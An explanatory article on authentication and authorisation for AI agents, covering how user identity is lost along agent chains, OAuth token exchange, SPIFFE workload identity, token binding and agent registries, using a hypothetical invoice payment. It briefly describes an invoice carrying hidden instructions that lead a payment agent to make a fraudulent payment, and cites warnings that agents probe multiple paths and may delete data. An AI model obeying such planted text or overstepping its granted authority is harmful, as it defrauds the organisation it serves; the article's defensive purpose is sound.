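# Identity controls for AI agents: carrying authentication and authorisation through automated workflows and into infrastructure protection

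## What is security context, and how do agents lose it?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might look up a customer record, edit a file or move money, and whoever runs the system it is acting on has to decide whether to allow it. Identity controls are the methods for making that decision. They use the security context of a request, which is the verifiable record of who asked, who is acting, for what task, and within what limits.

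A person who logs in to a bank and makes a transfer supplies most of that context directly. If the person asks an agent to make the transfer, and the agent passes parts of the job to other agents, the bank deals only with the last program in the chain. The bank can learn about the person and the earlier agents only from what the programs in between pass along, which by default is very little.

### The basic terms

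*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop. A user or another program gives the agent an instruction, which it sends to a language model with descriptions of the available tools and any results so far. The model's output specifies a tool, and the agent calls it and sends the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the model or the agent's code ends it. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and an IETF working group has since adopted the draft.

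A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call to read, change, compute or send something, such as a database query or a payment interface. A tool can also be another agent, which is how chains of agents form.

An agent's request must pass two checks before it takes effect. Authentication establishes that a party is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation determines whether that party may take a given action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that knowing for certain which agent is calling does not settle whether it may take a particular action for a particular person. A principal is the person, organisation or program whose authority a request uses. An agent system usually has several principals: the user, the company that runs the agent, the main agent, and any agents it calls on.

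The standard rule for granting access is least privilege. A user or program should have the minimum access its assigned task requires, according to the *least privilege* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Many identity controls for agents build on OAuth 2.0, a standard for letting one program use a person's data held by another without knowing the person's password. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Hardt (2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. The program has to store the password and gains access to far more than it needs, and the owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at an authorisation server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the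 printing service an access token.

A token is a digital statement of identity or permission, usually signed and short-lived, that a program sends with its requests. The printing service's token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of actions it permits (such as fetching these photos but not deleting them). The photo site checks the token before it sends any photos.

OAuth also lets a program obtain a token without a user's involvement, through the client credentials grant. The program presents its own credentials and receives a token for resources that it controls or that somebody arranged for it to access in advance. This suits a nightly backup job. It is also an easy way to connect one agent to another, but the token the agent receives does not identify a user.

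### Alice's invoice

We use one hypothetical example throughout. Alice, who works in finance, asks an assistant agent to pay an approved invoice for €1,200. The assistant delegates the reading to a document agent, which fetches the invoice and reports the payee and the amount. It delegates the payment to a payment agent, which calls the payment service, the system that moves the money.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, the question for any service is whether this agent may take this action for this party at this time. To answer it, the service needs separate authentication of the agent and the user, and a record of what the user meant to delegate. Suppose each of Alice's agents only logs in to the next system with its own credentials.

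| What the payment service needs to know | Where it drops out | What the service has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | When the assistant calls the payment agent. Alice logged in to the assistant, and her login goes no further. | At best the word "Alice" in a message, which anyone could have typed |
| Which agent is calling, and on whose instructions | When the payment agent calls the service. The assistant's login ended at the payment agent. | The payment agent's name |
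| For what task | In two stages. The assistant boils the request down to "pay this sum to this account", and the payment agent then sends only the payment details. | A payee and a sum |
| Up to what amount | When the payment agent calls the service. The €1,200 was a figure in a message, never a limit on the payment agent's login. | Whatever ceiling the payment agent has for all its work |
| Whether the approval still holds | When the document agent returns the invoice as text. "Approved" was true at the moment of reading. | Nothing |

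Every login in this chain succeeds. But suppose the document agent misses a decimal point and reads €1,200.00 as €120,000. The assistant passes the figure on, the payment agent requests a payment of that amount, and if the payment agent's general limit is high enough, the payment goes through. The payment service cannot distinguish this request from the one Alice made.

Giving the agents Alice's own password would not help much. The service would then identify only Alice, which is called impersonation, and the agents would be missing from the record instead. NIST's August 2026 article *Back to the Future* describes people handing their personal and work credentials to agents as common, and South notes that systems often log an agent's call as if the user had made it.

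Real protocols have this gap too. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol, in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could find one another and hand over tasks. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the specification and found that authentication runs only from one agent to the next. The protocol does not carry the original identity onward, so an agent further down the chain cannot verify whose request it is working on. The analysis assumed that every party follows the specification in full, with all optional safeguards enabled. A developer who wants Alice's identity to reach the payment service therefore has to add something to the protocol.

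Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built an addition of this kind for a simulated healthcare reimbursement workflow, where each claim has a maximum amount. They reduce the problem to three agents, A₀ → A₁ → A₂. A₂ has to authenticate A₁ and also verify that the request stays within the authority somebody granted at the start, because neither check can replace the other. Forwarding a copy of Alice's approval with each message is therefore not enough, since even good evidence of the original authority does not show who sent the request.

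The problem gets worse as the chain grows longer and crosses more organisations. South judges that existing OAuth methods work well for one agent using several tools inside one trust domain (a group of systems under one set of security controls), but less well once agents delegate to other agents or cross into other domains. For chains of several agents, *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along the chain verify that authority traces back to the original human.

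### Why a conventional program loses less

Ordinary software also hides the user behind a request. Companies have long run programs under service accounts, logins that belong to a program rather than a person. When a payment service receives a call from such an account, the call does not identify Alice either.

The difference is how much the service's owner can infer from the program's name. Suppose Alice's company had a conventional payment program that took each invoice from the approved list, compared the sum with the approval, and paid it. An engineer could read the code and confirm that the program had no other route to the payment service. The request would not include the task, the limit or the approval check, but they would not be lost, because they are in the code, which does the same thing every time.

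An agent's name does not support that inference. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, attribute the difference to control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps. In conventional distributed systems, developers specify in code which components call each other, and they keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent determines its steps at run time, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Surapani and colleagues add that the range of possible steps can grow without any change to the agent's code. For example, an agent approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email or payments because somebody connected a new tool.

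The path matters because different routes to the same goal require different permissions. The document agent might read the invoice itself, or send the scan to an outside text-recognition service, which would disclose the supplier's bank details to another company. Alice's right to see the invoice does not determine whether anyone may send it outside the company. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

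Some of the security context is uncertain even before the first handover. A click on a button marked "Pay invoice" clearly shows what the user intended, and an auditor can find it later. Alice instead types a sentence, and as South observes of such instructions, the agent has to work out from it both what she wants and how much authority she meant to give. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main agent then typically summarises the task, a second agent receives part of the summary, and the tool at the end receives a credential that identifies the running program but not the user.

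All this makes least privilege hard to apply, because whoever sets the permissions needs to know the task in advance. Whoever configures the payment agent does not know which invoices will come, so they will probably grant enough access for any of them. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. In its later article, NIST warns that agents "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to their goals, and that with broad access they may accidentally delete whole datasets.

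There is some disagreement about how new these problems are. The same article says they have plagued identity management for decades and that the standards to start fixing them already exist. That seems right for shared passwords and keys that never expire, but it is less convincing for the loss of context along a chain, where the article points to specifications still in development.

### Authorisation propagation

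Tallam (May 2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls the chain problem "authorisation propagation", meaning the problem of keeping access rules intact while agents retrieve data, delegate tasks and combine results. Tallam treats keeping the rules intact as a property of the whole workflow that has to hold at every point.

The paper models a workflow as a directed graph. Each node is an agent's action (retrieve, transform, synthesise or return), and each arrow is data flowing between actions. The function auth(s, r, t) returns "allow" or "deny" for subject s, resource r and time t, and delegate(s₁, s₂, t) returns the permissions that s₁ transfers to s₂ at time t. Familiar access-control systems mostly evaluate something like auth, one request at a time, so a workflow can pass every check and still go wrong. In the misread invoice example, the document agent is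 allowed to read invoices, the assistant is allowed to call the payment agent, and the payment agent is allowed to call the payment service. All three checks correctly return "allow", but none of them tests whether the €120,000 payment is connected to anything Alice asked for.

Tallam splits the problem into three parts. One is transitive delegation, which concerns how much authority each agent holds as work moves down a chain. If the payment agent inherits all of Alice's permissions, it has far more authority than it needs to pay one invoice. If it works only under its own account, it may lack the permissions to finish the job. Tallam wants something in between, where Alice's permission is necessary but not sufficient for the payment, authority never accumulates along the chain, and someone can revoke it at any link.

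Aggregation inference is a problem when a user is authorised to see each of two datasets but not what they reveal together. Temporal validity matters because an approval that was valid when the workflow began may stop being valid before it ends.

Tallam gives the example of a company acquisition in which an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the valuation. An orchestrating agent splits up the request, and a retrieval agent searches the deal room. The retrieval agent can't access a restricted workspace containing a memo about a contingent liability. Another agent then writes the summary from the documents retrieved. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but it should not be presented as complete, and checking each document separately would not catch that error.

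*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds session history, because whether an action is safe can depend on what has already happened. If the payment service is slow to reply and the payment agent tries again, the second payment of €1,200 matches the invoice and the payee and falls within the limit, just as the first did.

None of these problems requires an attacker. Tallam argues that they would remain even if prompt injection, which misleads an agent through the text it reads, were impossible. The paper includes some evidence that they occur in ordinary use.

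### Two failed bindings on a production platform

The evidence comes from a production enterprise AI platform, gathered while its engineers were stabilising the software. Users work in shared workspaces. When a user enters one, the platform is supposed to bind the session to that workspace, so that later requests reach only what belongs there. Tallam reports two ways this went wrong.

In one case, a gateway at the front of the platform passed each login check to a separate authentication service. When the binding to a workspace failed, the software between them silently fell back from a login valid for one workspace to one valid globally. The user had authenticated correctly, but nothing confined the session any more, and later requests reached resources outside the intended boundary.

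The other failure was in the interface through which users entered a workspace. It returned HTTP 200, the standard web code for success, even when the binding had not completed. Users believed they were working in isolation, but their actions ran with no workspace limit. The audit log also recorded a delegation that had never happened, so anyone who investigated later would have seen no sign of the failure.

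Neither case involved an adversary. Tallam attributes both to reasonable engineering decisions by competent people, who designed the systems to degrade gracefully when something breaks and to report success optimistically. The fix was to refuse the request, which engineers call failing closed. If the session does not bind to the workspace, both the request and the entry fail.

Tallam adds a third case, in which the platform accepted add-on components based on their credentials, without verifying the container images they ran from. Tallam says all three cases left a principal with broader authority than anyone intended. That fits the two binding failures, but for the third, the paper describes only what an unverified image could have done.

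This account comes from one company, Kamiwaza AI, where Tallam works. Tallam gives no count of the users or requests affected, and concedes that three cases from a single system do not prove the model. The faults were in the gateway and the entry interface, which were conventional software with fixed paths, and no AI model's decision widened access. So the cases are decent evidence that a platform can lose its limits in normal operation, but much weaker evidence that an agent's freedom to choose its steps causes the loss. An agent would add speed and persistence. A person who lands outside their workspace might notice unfamiliar files and stop, whereas a payment agent whose session has widened from "this invoice" to "all invoices" would probably continue.

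Failing closed would give Alice an error message and leave the supplier waiting for the €1,200 until somebody repaired the binding. Tallam accepts that some systems cannot tolerate a hard stop, and asks that any platform that continues with reduced access do so under an explicit rule, with a record of who is accountable.

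## How does an agent prove what it is?

When the payment agent calls the payment service, the service must first establish which agent is calling. But "agent" can refer to several things, and a credential that proves the identity of one may prove nothing about the others.

### What the identifier should name

| What "the agent" can mean | In Alice's company | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Payment software that a vendor sells to many companies | With each release |
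| The configured agent | That software as the finance department set it up, with its own prompt, tools and permissions | When someone edits the set-up |
| The running instance | One copy of the program on one machine (ten may run at the end of the month) | With every restart |
| The session | The work on Alice's €1,200 invoice | With every task |
| The model version | The language model that chooses the tool calls | When the company or the model's provider replaces it |

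Some existing standards don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. An OAuth client identifier, the name under which a program registers with an authorisation server, can refer to either. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that two IETF working groups discussed this ambiguity at a joint session in November 2026. The problem gets worse when an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, because it isn't obvious what a service needs to know about the subagent.

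Permissions are probably best assigned to the configured agent. Assigning them to the product would give the same software at another company access to these accounts, and assigning them to a running instance would mean setting them up again after every restart. When several instances are running, though, investigators will still want to know which one misbehaved.

Booth and colleagues asked in their concept paper whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. SpruceID, a company that sells digital credentials, proposed both in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). The agent would have a long-lived identity tied to its owner and operating environment, and separate short-lived permissions for each task. The payment agent could then keep its identity for years, while its permission to pay €1,200 would expire once it had made the payment.

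A long-lived name is a problem because the agent behind it can change. If the company switches to a different model, rewrites the prompt, or adds a tool that can create new payees, the name and permissions stay the same. The payment service cannot detect the change, and any testing that justified those permissions was done on a different agent.

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose using an agent's program as its identifier. Their system, BAID, records a cryptographic commitment to the program on a blockchain. This commitment is a value that changes if the code does. To authenticate, the agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program ran, without revealing anything about the program's private inputs. A thief with a stolen key would therefore also have to run the registered program. The team built a prototype and reports that checking a proof takes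 milliseconds. Producing a proof usually takes much more computation than checking one.

Under this scheme, every bug fix creates a new identifier, and someone has to carry the permissions and logs over to it. The identifier also doesn't cover a model that the program calls on a provider's servers, so the provider can replace that model without the identifier changing.

It is more practical to keep the name stable, record the prompt, tools and model version beside it, and require fresh approval when any of them changes. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, suggests storing the model version in the agent's directory record. The record's reliability depends on the process that updates it, so it helps to check some of the facts automatically.

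### Workload identity

Programs traditionally prove their identity with a password or key stored in a file, and anyone who can read that file can copy the secret. Workload identity replaces the stored secret with evidence of where and how the program is running. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. The payment agent would prove its identity as follows.

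1. An administrator writes a registration entry. The entry pairs a name, such as "finance/payment-agent" in the company's trust domain, with conditions that the program must meet. It might have to run under the "payments" service account, from a container image (a packaged copy of the program and its files) with a particular fingerprint.
2. A small SPIRE helper program runs on each machine. It first proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. SPIRE's own name for this helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.
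3. The payment agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity, over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up that process's account, container and image.
4. The helper compares these facts with the registration entries. If they match one, the payment agent receives a private key and a certificate for the name, signed by the central server. If they match none, it receives nothing.
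5. The helper renews the certificate before it expires. The default lifetime is one hour.

SPIRE can also issue a short-lived signed token instead of a certificate, for services that cannot use certificates.

The payment service can verify from the certificate that the company's own server recently issued this name to a process that met the conditions. Somebody who copies the program to a laptop and runs it there gets no certificate. If the container image includes the prompt and the tool list, and the entry specifies the image's fingerprint, changing the prompt or the tool list breaks the match until an administrator updates the entry. That would catch some of the silent replacements described above, but not a change to a model that runs elsewhere.

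The certificate contains no information about what the model is about to do. The €120,000 request from the misread invoice would still come from the right program on the right machine. The certificate also doesn't identify Alice. According to Kalyanasundaram, workload identity on its own is better for answering "what service is this?" than for determining on whose behalf the service is acting.

SPIFFE also cannot distinguish between agents that run in the same process. Some agent software runs several agents in one process and switches prompts between them. If Alice's assistant, document agent and payment agent shared a process, all three would get the same name, and the payment service could not accept payments from one and refuse them from the others. A company that wants separate identities has to run the agents in separate processes. Anyone with full control of the machine can also defeat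 the inspection by making another program look like the payment agent.

The method works best on servers that the company manages. If an agent runs on Alice's laptop under her own account, the operating system can't easily distinguish it from other programs she has started. The problem is even harder for consumer services, which NIST notes have little or no control over the identity of the agents that visit them. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless sign-in, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

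### Proof of possession

A bearer token works for whoever holds it. Suppose the payment agent writes its access token to a log file, which NIST lists among the common places for credentials to leak, and an attacker reads the log. The attacker sends the token to the payment service from another computer, with a request to pay €1,200 into a different account. The service checks the token's signature, expiry time and scope, and makes the payment because the token is genuine and passes every check.

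Proof of possession stops this by tying the token to a private key that only the agent holds. When the authorisation server issues the token, it includes a fingerprint of the agent's public key or certificate. The service then accepts the token only with fresh evidence that the sender holds the matching private key. The sender can supply that evidence in two standard ways.

One is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS the client also proves its identity, by using its private key to sign data unique to that connection. The service then checks that the fingerprint of the client's certificate matches the one in the token. The attacker who found the token in the log can connect only with a different certificate, so the service refuses.

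The other is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which works on each request instead of the whole connection. The agent attaches a signed proof containing the address it is calling, the type of request, the time, a random identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. If the attacker signs a new proof with another key, that key does not match the token. If the log also contained an old proof, the service can reject it because it is out of date or its identifier has already appeared.

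DPoP and mutual TLS both have gaps. A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request, which contains the payee and the amount, so a compromised gateway between the agent and the service could hold back a request, change the amount and send it on with a valid proof. Mutual TLS identifies the agent only to the endpoint of the encrypted connection. If that endpoint is a gateway in front of the payment service, the service has to rely on the gateway to identify the caller correctly. SPIRE's tokens are bearer tokens, so its certificates are safer where a service accepts both.

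The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group is still developing credentials for workloads that call one another through such intermediaries. In the design that Kalyanasundaram describes, the program sends an identity token and a second token that proves it holds the key. NIST counted WIMSE among the "emerging standards" in August 2026, and WIMSE was one of two groups that met in November to discuss what a client identifier refers to. SPIFFE, mutual TLS and DPoP are already available, and on 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

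Kalyanasundaram proposes matching the strength of an agent's credential to the risk of its task. A shared secret is acceptable only for low-risk agents in controlled environments. Higher-risk agents would use mutual TLS or sign their logins with a private key, and the riskiest actions would need an additional check, often by a person. This is sensible, but an agent's risk is hard to judge in isolation. The document agent would probably rank as low-risk because it only reads, but the payment agent pays whatever sum the document agent reports.

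Binding a token to a key is a good defence against leaked tokens, but none of these methods helps once an attacker controls the running agent. Malicious code inside the payment agent's process can use the private key just as the agent's own code does. Keeping the key in a hardware chip prevents the attacker from copying it, but not from using it within that process. The attacker may not need to break in at all. If an invoice contains hidden instructions and the model follows them, the payment agent makes the fraudulent request itself, with a valid certificate and a fresh proof, so binding the token does not stop it.

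### Registries, owners and retirement

A certificate expires within the hour, but the registration entry behind it lasts until someone deletes it. Companies already have trouble keeping track of these entries. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry report that found about 144 non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, for every human one. Most of the non-human identities had more access than they needed.

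An agent registry is an inventory meant to prevent this. In Kalyanasundaram's scheme, the company registers each agent under a unique identifier and records its purpose, model version, trust level, and who is liable for it. The company then gives the agent credentials and a minimal set of permissions. While the agent operates, the company monitors it, periodically replaces its keys, and periodically checks that it still needs its access and still has an owner.

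Lin and colleagues give a legal reason for requiring an owner. The law does not treat an AI system as a legal person and attributes an agent's actions to the party it acts for, so someone has to be answerable. Kalyanasundaram accepts either a person or a team as the owner. A named person is easier to hold to account but may leave the company, so it makes sense to name a person and repeat the check whenever staff change.

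When the company retires the payment agent, it deletes the registration entry, and the last certificate soon expires. Any keys the agent holds for outside services remain, as do the subagents it created and the permissions it passed on to them. Kalyanasundaram wants retiring an agent to also retire its subagents and revoke its delegations, because otherwise they continue with nobody responsible for them.

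Companies can do part of this with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, changing and removing accounts across many systems. If suitable fields were added, an administrator could use it to find every agent a departing manager owned. Booth and colleagues point out that SCIM provides neither authentication nor authorisation. It also cannot find unregistered agents. Kalyanasundaram notes that many people install agents as browser extensions or plugins, which a company's identity system does not detect.

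Few organisations seem to have a complete inventory of their AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, a US official, said that the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

Public directories let agents from different organisations find and recognise one another. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST consultation, includes a proposal from the domain-name seller GoDaddy for an Agent Name Service based on internet domain names. An entry in such a service could show that an agent belongs to whoever controls a company's domain, but not that the agent is competent or that anyone authorised it to place an order.

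### The dispute over foundations

Inside Alice's company, every system can rely on the same SPIRE server and login provider. But suppose her assistant asks the supplier's billing agent for a corrected invoice. The two companies share no such authority, and people disagree about what to use instead.

NIST and the OpenID Foundation's whitepaper both favour building on existing standards. South warns that if each vendor develops its own agent identity system, developers will have to keep building one-off integrations, and each system will have its own vulnerabilities. Kalyanasundaram, who points out that specialists have spent twenty years hardening the existing standards, would accept a new mechanism only for a requirement that those standards cannot meet. With SPIFFE, for example, two companies can exchange public keys and then verify each other's certificates.

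That works well for a regular supplier but less well for strangers, and the number of arrangements grows quickly. A thousand companies that all dealt with one another would need 499,500 separate key exchanges.

The alternative is to give the agent portable credentials. A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder controls with a private key and that no single authority issues. Anyone can look up the matching public key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder, which the recipient can check without contacting the issuer. Alice's company could issue the assistant a credential that permits it to query invoices on the company's behalf, and the supplier could verify the signature itself. SpruceID argues that OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM do not fully support permissions that move between systems, chains of delegation, or offline checks. Kalyanasundaram agrees that agents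 need portable credentials when they work outside the organisation.

The main difficulty is that a valid signature does not show that the signer deserves trust. A fraudster can create a decentralised identifier, call it "Alice's company" and sign anything with it. The supplier needs a way to know which issuers are real, so SpruceID lists trust registries among the requirements of its approach. A registry reintroduces a shared authority, but one registry could serve thousands of companies that would otherwise have to establish trust pair by pair. Defenders of existing standards can reply that domain names already connect keys to companies.

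A company called Hushmesh raises a more radical objection in a reader comment under NIST's August article. It argues that anyone who relies on an agent's identity also relies on the infrastructure, operators and key management of the organisation that runs it, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents combine across organisations. Hushmesh wants a new architecture that lets outsiders verify these dependencies. The problem is real, but decentralised identifiers alone do not remove it, because the agent's private key is still stored on somebody's server.

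Privacy complicates both positions. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the services it deals with could piece together much of this. SpruceID's approach lets the agent use a different identifier for each relationship and disclose only the necessary facts. Decentralisation does not guarantee this privacy, however. BAID conceals the user's real-world identity but publishes the link between the user's identifier and their agent on a blockchain, and a permanent public identifier makes activity easier to connect.

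The two camps agree more than they appear to. SpruceID describes its credentials as a complement to OAuth and SPIFFE. The Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, urged NIST to extend mature standards instead of replacing them, and counted verifiable credentials among the mature ones. The case for portable credentials looks fairly strong between organisations with no prior relationship, but weak inside a single company. Most of the arguments come from firms with something to sell, including Kalyanasundaram's employer, the identity software company WSO2. SpruceID made the useful suggestion that NIST build a demonstration comparing OAuth delegation with credential-based permissions on security, scalability and running costs.

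### The NIST project

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, could run such a test. It published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November.

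NIST has since published a summary of the comments, an online resource hub and two articles. The articles are the August one on credential practice and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which appeared on 27 October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", but the project is the same. In mid-November the project's status was still "Soliciting Comments", with feedback accepted on a rolling basis, and the page described the demonstration as a possibility. NIST has not yet published the practice guide that the concept paper promised as the final product, with worked examples from NCCoE laboratories.

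Even a finished guide may not settle the dispute over foundations, because the concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources to possible later phases, although the case for decentralised credentials is strongest for those agents.

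## How can a token show both the user and the agent?

The payment agent can prove which program it is, and Alice has logged in to the assistant. The payment service can use these facts only if both reach it with the payment request. That depends on whose credentials the payment agent presents.

### Three ways to act for Alice

Suppose Alice is allowed to make payments of up to €10,000, edit suppliers' bank details and read the salary budget. The payment agent could do her work in three ways.

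| Arrangement | Entry in the payment service's log | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Alice's credentials | "Alice paid €1,200" | Everything Alice can, including the bank details and the salary budget |
| The agent uses a service account that all the finance programs share | "finance-automation paid €1,200" | Whatever any of those programs needs, on behalf of anyone |
| The agent uses a delegated token | "payment-agent paid €1,200 for Alice" | What the token permits |

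If the money goes to the wrong account, only the delegated token's entry identifies both Alice and the agent. If the agent used Alice's credentials, nobody can tell its payments from hers. If it used the shared account, the entry doesn't even show which program paid.

NIST's August article describes the weaker arrangements that people still choose because they are quick to set up. Many run an agent on their own computer under their own user account, for instance to write software or prepare spreadsheets. The agent then has all the access of that account, and its commands look like the user's. Others give the agent a long-lived API key, a fixed secret that lets whoever holds it call a service. The key doesn't prove who is calling and usually gives access to the whole service. Companies also give short-lived agents credentials that last much longer than the agents do. In a comment under the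 article, the identity company Atsign describes each of these habits as "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon".

Moving to OAuth doesn't automatically fix this. NIST warns that companies can carry broad, role-based permissions over into a modern system. *AI Identity* adds that OAuth assumes a person consents at the time and one program calls one service. Developers who use OAuth unmodified for agents tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or fall back on a broad API key.

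Delegated tokens also work only with services that accept them. Some agents click through web pages in the user's browser, and South notes that a service can hardly distinguish such an agent from the user.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

The main standard for obtaining a delegated token is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard from 2020 by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It defines impersonation and delegation by what the receiving service can see. If A impersonates B, the service is in effect dealing with B, even if A holds only some of B's rights for a short time. If B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity and the service can see that A represents B.

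Alice's assistant would get a delegated token as follows.

1. Alice logs in, and the assistant receives a token that identifies her. This is the subject token. It can include a "may_act" entry naming the assistant as a program that may act for her.
2. The assistant obtains a token that identifies itself, such as the short-lived token that SPIRE can issue. This is the actor token.
3. The assistant sends both tokens to the authorisation server. The request also specifies where the assistant will use the new token (at the payment agent) and the scope it wants ("payments").
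4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether the assistant may act for Alice, using the "may_act" entry or its own policy.
5. If the checks succeed, the server signs and returns a new token.

The new token would contain something like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login-server",
  "aud": "payment-agent",
  "exp": 1796470200,
  "scope": "payments",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
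}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the server certifies by signing the token. "iss" is the issuer, "aud" is the audience (the only recipient that should accept the token) and "exp" is the expiry time, counted in seconds since 1970. "sub" is the subject, whose authority the request uses, and "act" is the actor, the party using that authority.

A company can adopt token exchange and still end up with impersonation. If the assistant sends only the subject token, the server in Jones and colleagues' example returns a token that identifies only Alice. Even if the assistant also sends an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token contains "act", so the company can only be sure by inspecting the tokens the server issues.

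The standard also lets a company decide whether the server must authenticate the program that requests the exchange. The company should require this, because otherwise anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. Requesting one token for several services is also risky. If the assistant lists the invoice archive and the payment service in one request and asks for "read" and "pay", it is asking for both permissions at both services. It should request a separate token for each service instead.

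### What the chain of actors records

The payment agent now holds a token addressed to itself, which the payment service should reject. It therefore makes its own exchange, with the token it received as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token. In the result, "aud" is the payment service and "sub" is still Alice, but "act" has grown:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
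}
```

The outermost entry is the current actor, and each deeper entry is an earlier one. Jones and colleagues require services to base their decisions on the token's main claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". The payment service therefore can't use the presence of a trusted assistant deeper in the list as a reason to approve a payment.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that the server that signed the latest token vouches for the whole list, but may have copied the earlier entries from a token it trusted without authenticating those agents itself. Anyone who relies on those entries is therefore relying on every server that handled the chain.

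The list can also omit an agent that affected the outcome. The document agent read the invoice and returned the text to the assistant, but it passed no authority to the payment agent. The token sent with the payment request therefore lists the assistant and the payment agent but not the document agent, even if that agent misread the amount. McGuinness's draft allows only one line of delegation per token, so investigators would need other logs to find the document agent.

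### Combining three sets of rights

Identifying Alice and the agent doesn't determine what the agent may do. A sensible rule is to allow an action only if it falls within Alice's rights (U), the agent's own rights (A) and the rights that Alice delegated for the task (D):

effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ D

Suppose the payment agent may make payments of up to €150,000, because some departments receive large invoices, but it may not edit suppliers' bank details. Alice has the rights given above.

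| Request | Within Alice's rights? | Within the agent's rights? | Delegated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 4471, €1,200, as Alice asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay invoice 4471, misread as €120,000 | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay invoice 4472, €900, which Alice never mentioned | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay a €60,000 invoice, as Alice asked | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
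| Change a supplier's bank details, as Alice asked | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

For amounts, the effective limit is the smallest of the three, so the agent can pay at most €1,200 for invoice 4471.

Token exchange doesn't calculate this intersection. The authorisation server can issue whatever rights its policy allows, so the company has to enforce the intersection in that server, the payment service or both.

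*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a system that computes a similar intersection at every request. In its example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has an active session in the engineering department, where Bob may view a folder. The agent can open the folder because its delegation comes from a user with access and its session covers the department. It loses access when the hour ends or someone removes the session. The session's scope limits the agent much as the agent's own rights do in Alice's case.

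Ibrahim and Li keep delegations and sessions in a live graph because the contents of a token are fixed once a server issues it. If Alice's limit fell to €1,000 one minute after the exchange, her token would still permit €1,200. The drawback is that every enforcement point has to consult a central engine, which they assume sits inside one trust domain. Short-lived tokens are a reasonable compromise when a central engine isn't practical.

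### The confused deputy

The intersection matters most when an agent has more power than the person instructing it. In the confused deputy problem, a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose Ben, an intern who may not make payments, asks the payment agent to pay €5,000 to a friend's company. If the agent uses the shared service account, the payment service checks that account's rights and pays. If the agent uses a delegated token, "sub" is Ben, who has no payment rights, so the intersection is empty and the service refuses the payment.

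This protection depends on the agent using the right token. An agent that holds tokens for both Alice and Ben could still attach Alice's token to Ben's request, so ordinary code, not the model, should select the token.

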